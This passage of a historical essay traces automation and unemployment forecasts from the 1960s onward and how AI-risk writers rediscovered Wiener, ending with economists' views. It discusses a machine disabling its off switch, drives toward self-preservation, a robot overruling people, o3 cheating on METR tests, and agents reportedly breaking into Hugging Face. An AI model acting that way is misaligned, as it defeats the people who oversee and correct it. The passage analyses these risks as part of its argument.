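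The debate ended "almost in an instant", according to The American Interest. Newspapers turned to the Vietnam War and civil rights, and then to inflation and pollution. Student radicals still disliked computers, but now because they associated them with regimentation. At Berkeley they treated the punch card as a symbol of it, and some burned their course registration cards along with their draft cards. By 1972 abundance looked more like a threat than a promise. That year *The Limits to Growth*, a report for the Club of Rome, used a computer model to warn that growing population and industry would exhaust the planet's resources.

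Some activists had tried to act on the job-loss warning. Tom Hayden, who had signed the Triple Revolution memorandum, and Todd Gitlin were leaders of Students for a Democratic Society, which set out to organise masses of displaced workers. In Catalyst's *The Robot Revolution That Never Came* (2022), the labour scholar Chris Tilly quotes Gitlin as writing that they had failed "to make a case for the quantitative impact of cybernation".

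Low unemployment was evidence against what the committee had said about the 1960s. The war and pollution were not evidence either way, but they helped end the debate. When factory jobs did begin to disappear, few people were still paying attention to automation, and politicians mostly blamed Japan.

### How the predictions turned out

Official American figures give a rough score.

| | 1964 | 1979 | 2000 | 2010 |
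|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in civilian jobs (millions) | 69 | 99 | 137 | 139 |
| Factory jobs in June (millions) | 15.8 | 19.6 | 17.3 | 11.5 |
| Unemployment rate (per cent) | 5.2 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 9.6 |
| Men aged 25 to 54 working or looking for work (per cent) | 97 | 94 | 92 | 89 |

The forecasts about the total amount of work were wrong. Employment doubled between 1964 and 2010, growing slightly faster than the adult population, mainly because more women took paid jobs. Unemployment peaked at 10.8 per cent in late 1982, far below the roughly 25 per cent of 1933, whereas Wiener had predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s seem a "pleasant joke".

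The productivity forecasts failed too. The Triple Revolution committee expected output per man-hour to grow even faster than the recent rate of 3.5 per cent a year. The American Interest puts growth at 2 per cent a year or less for most of the time since the 1960s. Over fifty years, output per hour grows 5.6-fold at 3.5 per cent a year, but only 2.7-fold at 2 per cent.

Slow growth also spoiled the hopes for leisure. In 1967 the futurist Herman Kahn and a co-author expected lower-middle-class Americans in 2000 to earn at least $82,000 in recent dollars while working two-thirds of the hours they had worked in 1965. The average working week has hardly changed since. Retired people got much of what extra leisure there was. A man who retired at 65 could expect to live another 13 years in 1960 and another 18 in 2020.

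The predicted loss of factory jobs came decades late. In 1963 Life magazine photographed a machine tool called the Milwaukee-Matic beside the 18 workers it could replace. Akst quotes a union official who told the magazine that 60 per cent of his members would lose their jobs unless the working week became shorter. But factories added 4 million jobs between February 1961 and August 1969, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and factory employment did not peak until June 1979. It then fell by only 12 per cent up to 2000, according to *New Perspectives on the Decline of US Manufacturing Jobs* (2018). It fell by a third in the next ten years.

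Machines had been saving labour all along. By Tilly's calculation, output per factory worker more than doubled between 1974 and 1997. The number of factory workers fell by only about 6 per cent in those years, so factories must have sold nearly twice as much. After 2000 their sales stopped keeping up with output per worker. Hernandez (2018), in *The fall of employment in the manufacturing sector*, put factory output at least 5 per cent above its level in 2000, but by then factories had about a quarter fewer workers. Imports took much of the demand that domestic factories would otherwise have met, and some economists blame trade and outsourcing for most of the lost jobs. The union official had correctly predicted the direction of factory employment, but some decades too early, and was only partly right about the cause.

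Office work followed a similar course. David Autor reports in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) that clerical and sales jobs grew as a share of employment from 1940 to 1980 and shrank afterwards. Donald Michael's forecast of disruption ran to 1985, so it roughly fits what happened to clerks. He also thought middle managers were in danger, but managerial and professional jobs grew even faster after 1980 than before.

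The most accurate predictions were about particular groups. In 1956 Daniel Bell called the idea of a jobless population silly, but he also wrote that many older workers might never find suitable jobs again and that some places would become depressed areas. After 1969, earnings fell much further for men without a high school diploma than for men as a whole. By Autor's count, middle-skill jobs, such as production, sales and office work, fell from 60 per cent of employment in 1979 to 46 per cent in 2012.

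Many men left the labour market altogether. According to Fortune's *Why Men Are Disappearing From the Workforce* (2016), a White House report found that 98 per cent of men aged 25 to 54 were working or looking for work in 1954, but only 88 per cent in 2013. The report attributed much of the decline to falling demand for less skilled labour, and a VoxEU analysis also gives falling demand more weight than men's own choices. Winship's *Declining Prime-Age Male Labor Force Participation* (2017) argues that weak demand does not adequately explain the decline. The timing partly supports him, since the sharp fall began in 1965, when factories were hiring.

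Whatever the cause, the unemployment rate does not count these men. The Triple Revolution committee had complained about this kind of omission in 1964, and its complaint was a better guide to the next fifty years than its forecast.

### Leontief tries again

Wassily Leontief returned to the subject in the early 1980s, when unemployment was higher than at any time since the 1930s. In a 1982 article for Scientific American, he argued that until the 1940s a shrinking working week had absorbed much of the labour that machines saved, but that the week had then stopped shrinking. He wanted people to share the remaining work through shorter hours, and to receive more of their income from sources other than wages.

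Leontief then tried to supply the numbers that earlier warnings had lacked. In *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (1986), he and Faye Duchin applied his input-output analysis to the amount of each kind of labour that every industry needs per unit of output. They adjusted those amounts for robots and computers, but did not change the goods the economy had to produce. In their fastest scenario, the country could make the goods of 2000 with about 20 million fewer workers than the old technology required, a reduction of more than a tenth. Clerical workers would fall from about 18 per cent of the workforce to 11 per cent.

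This was a calculation of labour saved, which would amount to a forecast of unemployment only if people bought nothing extra. They bought a great deal more, and unemployment in 2000 was 4 per cent. Leontief was right that the clerical share of employment would fall, though it fell by less than in the model. Like the committee in 1964, he had no good way to estimate demand for things people did not yet buy.

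### A standard example for economists

High unemployment after the financial crisis of 2008 revived the fear of automation, and economists responded by pointing to the 1960s. In 2013 Frank Levy and Richard Murnane reprinted part of the Triple Revolution memorandum to show how familiar the worry was. They argued that the previous generation had overlooked how rigid computers are and how flexible people are. This is a fair criticism of the committee that wrote the memorandum, but not of the whole generation, since Herbert Simon had made the same point in 1960. In *The new industrial revolution*, Hern (2013) reported their argument for the New Statesman but thought it left out most people's fear that employers would take all the gains.

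Timothy Taylor wrote on Conversable Economist that the fear of the 1960s was "unfounded". When he meets people who expect technology to destroy jobs, he sometimes brings up the commission, and they usually answer that today's machines are different. Taylor replies that the important question is how an economy adjusts, and that people in many eras have thought their own was unique. He concedes that economists still disagree about whether technology will go on eliminating "jobs, not work".

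Autor's 2015 paper is the most careful version of the argument. He opens with a 1961 Time article called "The Automation Jobless" and with the commission, then asks why so many jobs remain after two centuries of labour-saving machines. His main answer is that automating some tasks makes the remaining ones more valuable. Suppose a product is worth $100 if a machine and a worker both do their parts correctly, and nothing otherwise. Raising the worker's success rate from 80 to 90 per cent adds $5 to the product's average value if the machine works half the time, and $10 if it always works.

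His best-known example is the bank teller. The number of cash machines in the United States quadrupled between 1995 and 2010, yet the number of tellers rose from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Because each branch needed fewer tellers, branches were cheaper to run, and banks opened more of them. Tellers spent less time counting money and more time selling loans and credit cards. Autor warns against treating this case as typical. Deregulation also encouraged banks to open branches, and tellers still became a smaller share of the workforce.

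He also explains when workers do not gain. A labourer who can use a shovel but cannot drive an excavator will probably see his pay fall. People whose work becomes more valuable may still gain little if many others can easily take up the same work, as in cleaning and food service. And if customers buy little more of a product when its price falls, the industry needs fewer people, though the money customers save may create jobs elsewhere.

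Autor concludes that automation has changed which jobs exist and what they pay without reducing their number, and that the squeeze on middle-skill jobs is unlikely to continue very far. But he writes that no economic law guarantees that every adult can earn a living from "sound mind and good character". He also reports, without disputing it, the objection that past experience cannot settle what new machines will do. He thinks good outcomes depend on heavy investment in education. If machines did make labour superfluous, he thinks the problem would be how to share the wealth, and judging by history, he has little hope that people would settle that easily.

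His optimism about the future also depended on his view that tasks people cannot reduce to rules, such as writing a persuasive paragraph or developing a hypothesis, would remain very hard to automate. He recognised that machine learning might get round this difficulty, but found its results in 2015 "typically only so-so". Language models now routinely write persuasive paragraphs, which weakens his forecast but does not affect his account of the past.

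The other standard reference, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth's *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015), appeared in the same journal issue. It examined the worries that machines would replace workers, that they would make work dehumanising, and that technological progress would run out. Its history runs mainly from the late eighteenth century to the early twentieth and does not cover the debate of the 1960s, so it provides independent evidence only about earlier alarms.

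They found that machines did not cause large-scale unemployment during the Industrial Revolution, because early machinery could replace only a few human abilities and because new products created new trades. But factories destroyed the handloom weavers' trade within about a generation. They cite an estimate that British wages rose less than 30 per cent between the 1780s and the mid-1850s. They write that, on many estimates, workers' pay took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity.

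Mokyr and his colleagues are less certain about the future than people who cite them sometimes suggest. They call it "frighteningly plausible" that this time will be different, since machines may acquire abilities that earlier ones lacked. They still judge permanent mass unemployment highly unlikely, because comparative advantage should leave most workers with useful tasks. But they accept that some of those tasks may pay badly, and propose that governments may have to top up wages and provide more food, housing and health care. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* answered with an argument Wiener would have recognised. It argued that earlier machines had replaced backs and hands but left people as the "cybernetic control mechanisms", and that machines were now taking over that role too.

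Neither paper supports the conclusion that people can stop worrying about automation because earlier worries proved wrong. Autor lists the commission's main proposals, which short accounts of the episode usually leave out. The commission's members thought prosperity alone would not be enough for the people last in line for jobs, and the earnings of the least educated men suggest they were right. In 2013, Akst concluded from the same history that the real issue was distribution, and therefore politics.

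### What historians saw in it

Historians have mostly asked a different question from economists, who wanted to know how many jobs machines destroyed. In *Forces of Production* (1984), David Noble asked who chose the machines, and compared two ways to automate a machine tool. With record-playback, a skilled machinist made a part once while the equipment recorded his movements, and the machine then repeated them. With numerical control, a programmer in an office wrote the instructions from a drawing. Noble argued that managers preferred numerical control largely because it took power away from workers on the shop floor, and that the Air Force paid for its development.

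His case is strong evidence that engineers had more than one way to automate. It is weaker evidence that the rejected method could have fully replaced the chosen one, because the Air Force wanted aircraft parts with curves that a machinist could hardly cut by hand. Either way, counting jobs would not measure what a machinist lost if he kept his job but spent it watching a tape run.

In *Labor's End*, Resnikoff (2022) treats automation as an ideology. He argues that talk of a workless future helped employers speed up work and break it into less skilled jobs. In the University of Illinois Press's *Q&A With Jason Resnikoff*, he said that businesses bought computers on the promise of needing fewer clerks and then needed more. If he is right, the job-loss warning failed partly because its supporters had believed the sales claims made for the machines.

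This fits the growth of office work before 1980. Tilly objects in his review that it fits factories less well, because output per factory worker could hardly have quadrupled in fifty years just from making people work faster. He adds that new equipment often broke down until people learned to run it, which helps explain why factories that installed it did not always need fewer workers at first.

Amy Sue Bix's *Inventing Ourselves Out of Jobs?* (2000) follows the American debate about machines and jobs from 1929 to 1981, focusing on the Depression. She describes how company leaders and prominent scientists responded to fears about machines with a publicity campaign of advertisements, speeches and World's Fair exhibits. Public confidence in technology was therefore not simply a conclusion from employment figures, though the campaign doesn't make the optimism wrong. A writer at Econlib concluded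 from her book that the issue largely disappeared after 1940, when Keynesian theory gave economists another explanation for unemployment. It had returned by the time of the 1955 hearings.

Gregory Woirol's 1996 history of the debates over technological and structural unemployment, quoted by Mokyr and his colleagues, describes an earlier loss of interest in the late nineteenth century, when living standards were plainly rising and economists stopped regarding the effect of technology on employment as "a relevant problem". Mokyr and his colleagues also observe that fears about technology often return when growth is weak. That is a good reason to be equally suspicious of alarm during a slump and reassurance during a boom, including the boom in which the Automation Commission wrote its report.

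### Machine goals and Joseph Weizenbaum

The economists judged Wiener's warning about jobs, but neither 2015 paper tested his warning about machine goals. Mokyr and his colleagues mention in their opening lines that people have long seen technology as "possibly uncontrollable", then turn to three other worries. Autor came close to the subject when he noted that programmers cannot find out from a machine-learning program why it does what it does. He treated this as a limit on such programs' usefulness, whereas Wiener had thought it could keep people from stopping a machine in time.

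Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT and the best-known critic of computing in the 1970s, had different concerns again. In the mid-1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. It understood nothing, yet his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it, and some psychiatrists thought such programs might one day treat patients. These reactions disturbed him enough to write *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976).

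Weizenbaum argued that there are things computers should not do even if they can. John McCarthy had once asked what a judge knows that nobody could tell a computer. Weizenbaum thought the question missed the point, because a judge needs the understanding of people that comes from living as one, and it would be wrong to let a program pass sentence, however good it was. Neither better engineering nor a better-stated goal would answer this objection. But the objection gives little guidance about the many tasks, such as running a power station, that most people are happy to give to machines.

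One part of Weizenbaum's book did continue Wiener's argument. He described large programs that many people had patched over the years until nobody understood them, although organisations could no longer manage without them. He quoted Wiener's 1960 warning that people might understand a machine too late, and thought it had already come true. These programs did not learn, and programmers had written every line, yet no one could predict what they would do. Weizenbaum had therefore identified another way for the same danger to arise, which Samuel's reply to Wiener did not cover.

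In his review, "An Unreasonable Book", McCarthy called Weizenbaum's book moralistic and incoherent. He objected that moralising that is both vehement and vague invites abuse by people in authority. The two men argued mostly about which decisions people should keep for themselves, and did not address how to state the goal of a decision already handed to a machine.

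## How AI risk writers rediscovered Wiener, 2000 to 2020

Joseph Weizenbaum still quoted Wiener's warning about machine goals in 1976, but few computer scientists did so over the next thirty years. Writers on AI risk now quote it so often that Wiener can look like the founder of their subject. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey of research on making language models act on human values, credits him with having "initiated" the concern.

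Today's writers who cite Wiener for an idea may have learned it from him, directly or through others. They may also have reached it separately, found out later that Wiener had it first, and cited him as a forerunner. Cybernetics shaped modern thinking about AI risk only if writers got the idea from Wiener, though citing a famous forerunner may still help an argument get a hearing.

Citations and writers' own accounts of how they came to the subject are better evidence of Wiener's influence than resemblances to his work. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, imagined a wish-granting device whose owner asks it to get his mother out of a burning building. The building explodes and throws her body clear. This is very close to *The Monkey's Paw*, which Wiener had cited, but anyone who knew a few fairy tales about wishes could have written it without reading him.

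### Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro

In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to work on the risks of AI. Luke Muehlhauser, its director in 2012, wrote in his history of the subject, *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012), that Yudkowsky owed his start to Vernor Vinge, a novelist and professor of computer science. A page by Vinge about creating minds greater than our own convinced Yudkowsky that creating such minds was the most important thing in the future.

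Yudkowsky's book-length 2001 essay, "Creating Friendly AI", cited hardly any earlier work. Muehlhauser lists dozens of publications it could have cited, including one by Warren McCulloch and three by I. J. Good, but none by Wiener. As late as January 2006, Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could discern, "there are no existing major works to cite". He had therefore not knowingly taken the idea from Wiener.

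Yudkowsky might have absorbed Wiener's ideas indirectly. In a 1984 afterword to one of Vinge's stories, Marvin Minsky discussed how hard it is to get machines to do what we want. Minsky had worked at MIT in Wiener's last years, but he denied that Wiener had influenced him, and nobody has shown that the afterword influenced Yudkowsky.

The case that modern AI risk writing drew on Good is much stronger than the case for Wiener. Vinge popularised Good's argument about an intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky cited Good in a 2008 book chapter. Good had also belonged to the Ratio Club, a London dining club where British cyberneticians met in the 1950s. Cybernetic circles therefore did influence modern AI risk writing, but mainly through the idea that machines might improve themselves very quickly, which was separate from Wiener's argument about badly stated goals.

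In 1970 Good called for an association to discuss the implications of superhuman machines, and hoped people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. Muehlhauser found no such association until 1991 at the earliest.

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom came to AI through the extropians mailing list, which he joined in 1995. It was an online forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) mentions Wiener in an endnote, as an exception among pioneers who had mostly ignored the risks. Bostrom had been writing about superintelligence for 17 years by then, so he seems to have taken up Wiener after starting his own work on the subject.

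Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that almost any goal gives a capable machine reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. He based the argument on the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Von Neumann belonged to Wiener's circle, but their theory was not part of cybernetics. Wiener had remarked in his 1960 paper that von Neumann's theory of games had little to do with how game-playing machines worked.

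A second post by Muehlhauser (2012), also called *AI Risk & Opportunity*, gives a timeline of new ideas about AI catastrophe up to 1993. It includes Samuel Butler, Turing, Good and Vinge but omits Wiener. Muehlhauser instead traced the danger of badly stated goals to *With Folded Hands*, a 1947 story by Jack Williamson. Its robots must "serve and obey and guard men from harm", so they stop people from doing anything risky and lobotomise those who resist.

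Muehlhauser had at least come across Wiener's name. In a comment under the timeline, he quoted a 1974 article by the philosopher Laszlo Versenyi, who discussed Wiener's "slave paradox", the difficulty of wanting a machine to be both intelligent and subservient. Versenyi thought that a robot would be perfectly safe only if its makers knew all their own purposes, including future ones. A few philosophers had remembered Wiener's argument, but Muehlhauser, a well-read specialist in AI risk, did not yet regard it as a landmark.

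In 2013 a researcher working on a project for MIRI read about Wiener and noticed that his fears of a sorcerer's apprentice paralleled the institute's own. Writers on AI risk had good reason to want a predecessor like Wiener. One reader of Muehlhauser's history asked him to add Vinge's academic title, because people often dismissed AI risk as science fiction. Wiener was even more useful because he was a famous MIT professor and had published his warning in Science.

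### What Russell took from the 1960 paper

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, did the most to make Wiener's sentence about purpose famous. The standard AI textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig had long credited Wiener as a founder of control theory, but Russell traces his own proposal for safer AI to an evening in Paris. According to *AI and Uncertainty*, he was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, which he was about to rehearse with a choir, when it struck him that what matters is the overall quality of human experience.

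In the slides for a talk at MIRI, *AI: The Story So Far*, Russell put a shortened version of Wiener's sentence beside King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Wiener had written of machines with which people "cannot efficiently interfere", and Russell's version has "cannot interfere effectively". *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021), a survey of the field, opens with the same altered words. It cites Wiener's paper, but the wording suggests that Gabriel and Ghazavi took the quotation from Russell or someone who had copied him.

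The cut changed the argument more than the altered words did. Wiener said people might be unable to interfere because the machine's action is too fast and irrevocable. Russell left this out and gave a different reason. A robot told to fetch coffee cannot fetch it once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent this even if it places no value on its own survival. The operator then fails because the machine has disabled the switch, rather than because he learns too late that he should use it. Russell's version also covers slow machines, but it requires the machine to understand what the switch does.

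Wiener wanted people to make quite sure that they had put the right purpose into the machine, but Russell thinks they can seldom do this. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell uses the term "standard model of AI" for the usual approach, in which a system pursues a fixed and known objective. In his slides he listed control theory among the fields that make the same assumption, so his criticism covers Wiener's own technical work. For example, Wiener's anti-aircraft predictor minimised the average squared error, an objective Wiener had chosen.

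An incomplete objective can cause trouble even in a careful design. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports that one researcher often got stuck in San Francisco behind self-driving cars that had stopped for something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind. The cars were following their programmers' instruction to avoid moving objects.

In Russell's alternative, the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it treats human behaviour as evidence about them. In an essay for Edge, a website for scientists' ideas, he described a household robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning. The robot learns that its owner wants coffee, and that coffee is therefore worth making, without coming to want coffee itself.

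### Why uncertainty protects the off switch

Suppose a robot tidying an office finds a pile of old papers. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that the owner wants them shredded, which would be worth 10 points to her, and a 30 per cent chance that she needs them, in which case shredding them would be worth minus 15. The robot can shred the papers, do nothing, or announce its plan and let her switch it off.

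| | She wants them shredded (70%) | She needs them (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shred now | +10 | −15 | +2.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Announce the plan and leave the switch alone | +10 | 0 | +7 |

The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, because the owner will use it only when shredding would be a mistake. A robot with the fixed goal of clearing the desk would gain nothing from her decision and could lose 10 points. Similarly, a controller unsure whether Wiener's factory owner wanted bottles or profits would have a reason to ask him before it filled the warehouse.

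This improves on Wiener's advice because it gives the machine itself a reason to accept correction. But the result depends on the owner's judgement. If she gives the wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, leaving the decision to her yields only 2.4 points on average, slightly less than shredding at once. Russell acknowledged that people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, and a robot that took this into account might decide to overrule them.

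The protection also weakens as the robot becomes more confident. At 99 per cent certainty, asking adds only 0.15 points, so even a small penalty for waiting would outweigh it. That is fine if the robot is right, but if it has drawn the wrong conclusion from her behaviour, it will shred her tax records without asking. The method does not solve Wiener's problem of speed either, since a machine that has to act within a second can't wait for an answer.

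Russell is wary even of the phrase "putting values" into machines. Gardels calls doing so "risky business" in the headline to an exchange with him in *Human-Compatible AI*. Russell agrees with Wiener that a capable machine with the wrong purpose is dangerous, but rejects the assumption that someone should put a finished purpose into it. Wiener moved partway toward this view in 1964, when he suggested that an expert translator should teach a translation machine by judging its work, but he did not suggest making the machine uncertain about its goal.

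### The 2013 study for MIRI

MIRI's researcher also examined Wiener's other warning, about automation and unemployment, as part of a project called "Can we know what to do about AI?". *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* (2013) concluded that his predictions about jobs looked naive in hindsight. Unemployment had been around 6 per cent when he was writing and around 7 per cent in later decades, far below the levels of the Great Depression.

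The study attributed this to his method. Wiener had relied on one relatively strong argument, that employers would dismiss workers whose jobs machines could do, when he should have weighed many weaker ones. He had also neglected economics and made too little effort to understand why others did not share his fears.

To show what he had missed, the study quoted an example by Yudkowsky, who rejected the idea that automation was causing lasting unemployment. In the example, a hot dog takes 2 units of labour and a bun takes 1, so 30 units produce 10 of each. If machinery halves the labour in a hot dog, some workers can move to making buns, and the same 30 units produce 15 of each without anyone losing a job.

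The example explains why saving labour need not destroy jobs, but it assumes that customers want 50% more hot dogs and that people can still make buns more cheaply than machines can. One commenter pointed out that Wiener was describing a world in which the second assumption fails. If machines could do any job that a person of average ability can do, for less than that person needs to live on, moving workers from hot dogs to buns would not help.

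Another commenter objected that events had not refuted Wiener, because his claim that the average person would have nothing to sell applied only once machines had devalued the human brain, and by 2013 they had devalued mostly human limbs. This is a fair reading of Wiener's sentence. The study's author replied that Wiener seemed to have a short time scale in mind, but a critic who had read some of Wiener's writings found no dates in them.

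The study was right about this. Wiener had told Walter Reuther to expect a critical situation within ten to twenty years, and he repeated the figure in both editions of his book. His forecast for the 1960s failed mainly because the machines came much later than he expected. His claim about what would happen after they came, which he had supported with no figures, was still untested in 2013. Better economics would have helped him with that claim, but he could not have used it to predict how long the engineering would take.

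The study had weaknesses of its own. The author relied mainly on one secondary paper and told commenters that he had not looked deeper, because he had decided the case was not very relevant. He also accepted the claim that the number of American industrial workers began a historic decline in the 1960s, but factories added about 4 million jobs during that decade's boom.

His advice to prefer many weak arguments to one strong one was awkward for MIRI, because in 2013 the case for fearing superhuman machines also depended largely on a chain of reasoning, with few observations to support it. The reasoning could still have been right, but the advice was a good reason to look for experiments, which later researchers could run on actual AI systems.

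### *Possible Minds*

*Possible Minds* (Brockman, 2019) collects 25 essays on AI that take Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* as their starting point. Its editor, John Brockman, a literary agent for scientists, had discussed *Cybernetics* with artists in the 1960s. But in the manuscript of *Possible Minds*, then titled *Deep Thinking*, he wrote that he had not read *The Human Use of Human Beings* until 2016, when its foresight shocked him.

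Brockman let the contributors decide whether to mention Wiener, and Kirkus Reviews found that most of them "nod respectfully" to him. This is weak evidence of influence, because Brockman had chosen Wiener as the theme. The computer designer Danny Hillis went further and told AI researchers that they were "executing its road map" without realising it. He may be right about feedback, which engineers use every day under other names, but his claim doesn't describe well how Yudkowsky or Bostrom came to worry about AI.

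The contributors who admired Wiener did not all give the same warning. Russell took his essay's title from Wiener's sentence about purpose and argued that a superhuman machine might be impossible to stop. Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype, wrote that continued progress in AI could start a runaway process that would probably kill everyone. Tallinn's warning goes far beyond Wiener's book, in which Wiener judged the machines of his day too crude to take control by themselves. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought the situation was worse than Wiener's worst fears, but he worried mainly about companies exploiting people's data.

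In *Possible Minds*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2019) called Wiener's book both "remarkably prescient" and "remarkably wrong". He credited cybernetics with important engineering, including automated assembly lines, but considered its wider application to society an almost complete failure.

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker praised Wiener for explaining purpose in terms of feedback but rejected his warning about machines. He saw a tension between Wiener's faith in open societies and his dread of technology, and argued that a society that learns from its mistakes will adapt machines to human needs. Death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent from their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. Pinker credited this decline to governments and engineers who studied accident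 statistics and changed rules and designs.

This is impressive evidence about dangers that cause many separate accidents. It is less relevant to Wiener's 1960 argument, which was about actions too fast and irrevocable for anyone to correct. The tension is also smaller than Pinker suggests, because a society can correct its mistakes only if somebody points them out, preferably before they are made.

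Pinker called the stories about misaligned goals "self-refuting" because they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it. They also require a machine that can rewire brains but misunderstands a simple request. He argued that balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means are part of intelligence, not extras that engineers might forget.

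Pinker's point about misunderstanding is a good reply to Wiener's literal-minded genie, but it conflicts with his argument in the same essay that clever machines need not want power, because "being smart is not the same as wanting something". By the same reasoning, a machine may understand exactly what people mean and not be motivated to do it. This seems to have been true of OpenAI's o3, which cheated in METR's tests.

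Pinker's point about testing is stronger, because developers do test their systems and fix many faults, though tests can miss some. In 2019 he could also write that no AI program had made a move towards taking over the lab, and that AI systems worked only on narrow, well-defined problems. Neither observation is a safe basis for reassurance after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

### Wiener as a false prophet

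Other sceptics cite Wiener as an alarmist whom events proved wrong. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about old fears of new technology, places him in a line from Samuel Butler to Geoffrey Hinton and Yudkowsky, and says his prophecies "didn't come true". It mocks the belief that this time is different. Wiener held that belief himself, arguing that the machines of 1959 were far more dangerous than those Butler had known.

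This is fair about the job losses Wiener predicted for the 1960s, but it doesn't fairly test his warning about machine goals, since for decades almost nobody gave a learning machine the authority to do serious harm. The warning was also conditional. Wiener told U.S. News & World Report in 1964 that there was definitely a danger "if we don't take a realistic attitude". A reader of the newsletter added that people in Wiener's time had underestimated how hard such machines would be to build, and that an early alarm does not show that a later one is false.

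Pessimists Archive also asserts that Wiener's concerns have "no doubt" influenced today's, but gives no evidence. If modern writers had simply inherited Wiener's fears, the sceptics would have a stronger case, because his failures would reflect on those writers too. Independent discovery helps the other side a little, since an argument that several people reach on their own is less likely to be one man's eccentricity. It doesn't help much, because they all knew the same stories about wishes, and a shared assumption can mislead people who have never read each other.

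Sceptics who use Wiener this way tend to leave out his conditions and treat his two warnings as one. Writers on AI risk tend to quote his sentence about purpose but leave out his failed forecast about jobs, which shows that a brilliant man can be badly wrong about timing. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of the ways AI could harm society, names Wiener among those who gave early warnings but mentions only the difficulty of giving machines the right purpose.

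Both sides also say little about Wiener's fear that the machines' owners would use them to control everyone else, though *Why Technologists Fail to Think of Moderation as a Virtue*, a review of *Possible Minds*, praises him for criticising corporations and the military. For the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener cut the original closing chapter, "Voices of Rigidity", which attacked powerful institutions from the Catholic Church to the FBI.

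## How economists judge AI risk arguments, 2015 to 2026

Economists usually want a warning to include a mechanism linking cause to harm, a measurable quantity, a date by which the harm should appear, and an account of how prices and new work would respond. Wiener's warning about job losses had a mechanism and a date, but no figures and almost nothing about new work. The last omission mattered most, because economists usually reply to fears about machines by arguing that lower prices lead people to buy more of the same product or of something else.

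Some recent warnings about jobs are easier to test. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within five years, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). That can be checked in 2030. An economist would still want to know why customers would not buy much more legal advice or software if it became cheaper, and what the people who lost their jobs would do next.

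Warnings about catastrophe describe a mechanism, a capable machine pursuing a goal that nobody wanted, but the probability is hard to estimate. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. These estimates are opinions, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against.

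Prices also give less protection against a catastrophe. A company whose AI cheats customers will lose business, so it has a reason to fix the fault, but a company whose AI kills millions of people bears only a tiny part of the loss. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality, and it is a standard reason to expect companies to spend too little on safety. Jones thinks the result is almost certainly inefficient without intervention.

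### Small, large and slow effects

The best-known small estimate of AI's effect on productivity came in 2024 from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who won a Nobel Prize later that year. He multiplied the share of work that AI would take over by the saving on that work. He estimated that AI could help with about a fifth of tasks, and that companies would find it profitable for just under a quarter of those within ten years, or about 4.6 per cent of all work. If AI cuts the cost of this work by 15 per cent, the economy produces about 0.7 per cent more from the same labour and capital after a decade, or 0.07 per cent a year.

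According to Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of these inputs and estimated 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times as much. The method is clear, but a few guesses determine the answer.

Acemoglu's guesses also soon became outdated, because they described the models of 2023. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) note in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that AI scores on one set of software engineering problems rose from 4.4 to 71.7 per cent between 2023 and 2024. By July 2026 Acemoglu was saying that recent advances had made him more worried about near-term disruption, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *We are driving in the fog*. But official productivity figures were still consistent with his guesses at the end of 2025. Output from given amounts of labour and capital had grown by about 1 per cent a year over the previous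 five years, a rate that is not unusual.

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, has studied what would happen if AI could do nearly everything people do. In a 2024 model that Karger and colleagues summarise, productivity grows by more than 18 per cent a year, enough to double output about every four years, while wages collapse unless the government redistributes income. Wages can rise for a time in such models because people are still needed for the tasks that machines can't do. Once machines can do those too, nobody will pay a worker more than the machine costs. Wiener made the same point when he compared machines with slave labour, but he gave no account of prices.

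Korinek gives a mechanism and quantities, and he accounts for how prices would respond. The weak point of his argument is the date, which depends on when such machines arrive and how fast companies adopt them. With a co-author, he has also argued that society should phase out work gradually, beginning with people who produce little and value their jobs for little besides the income. He therefore does not regard the end of work as a disaster in itself, provided people have another income.

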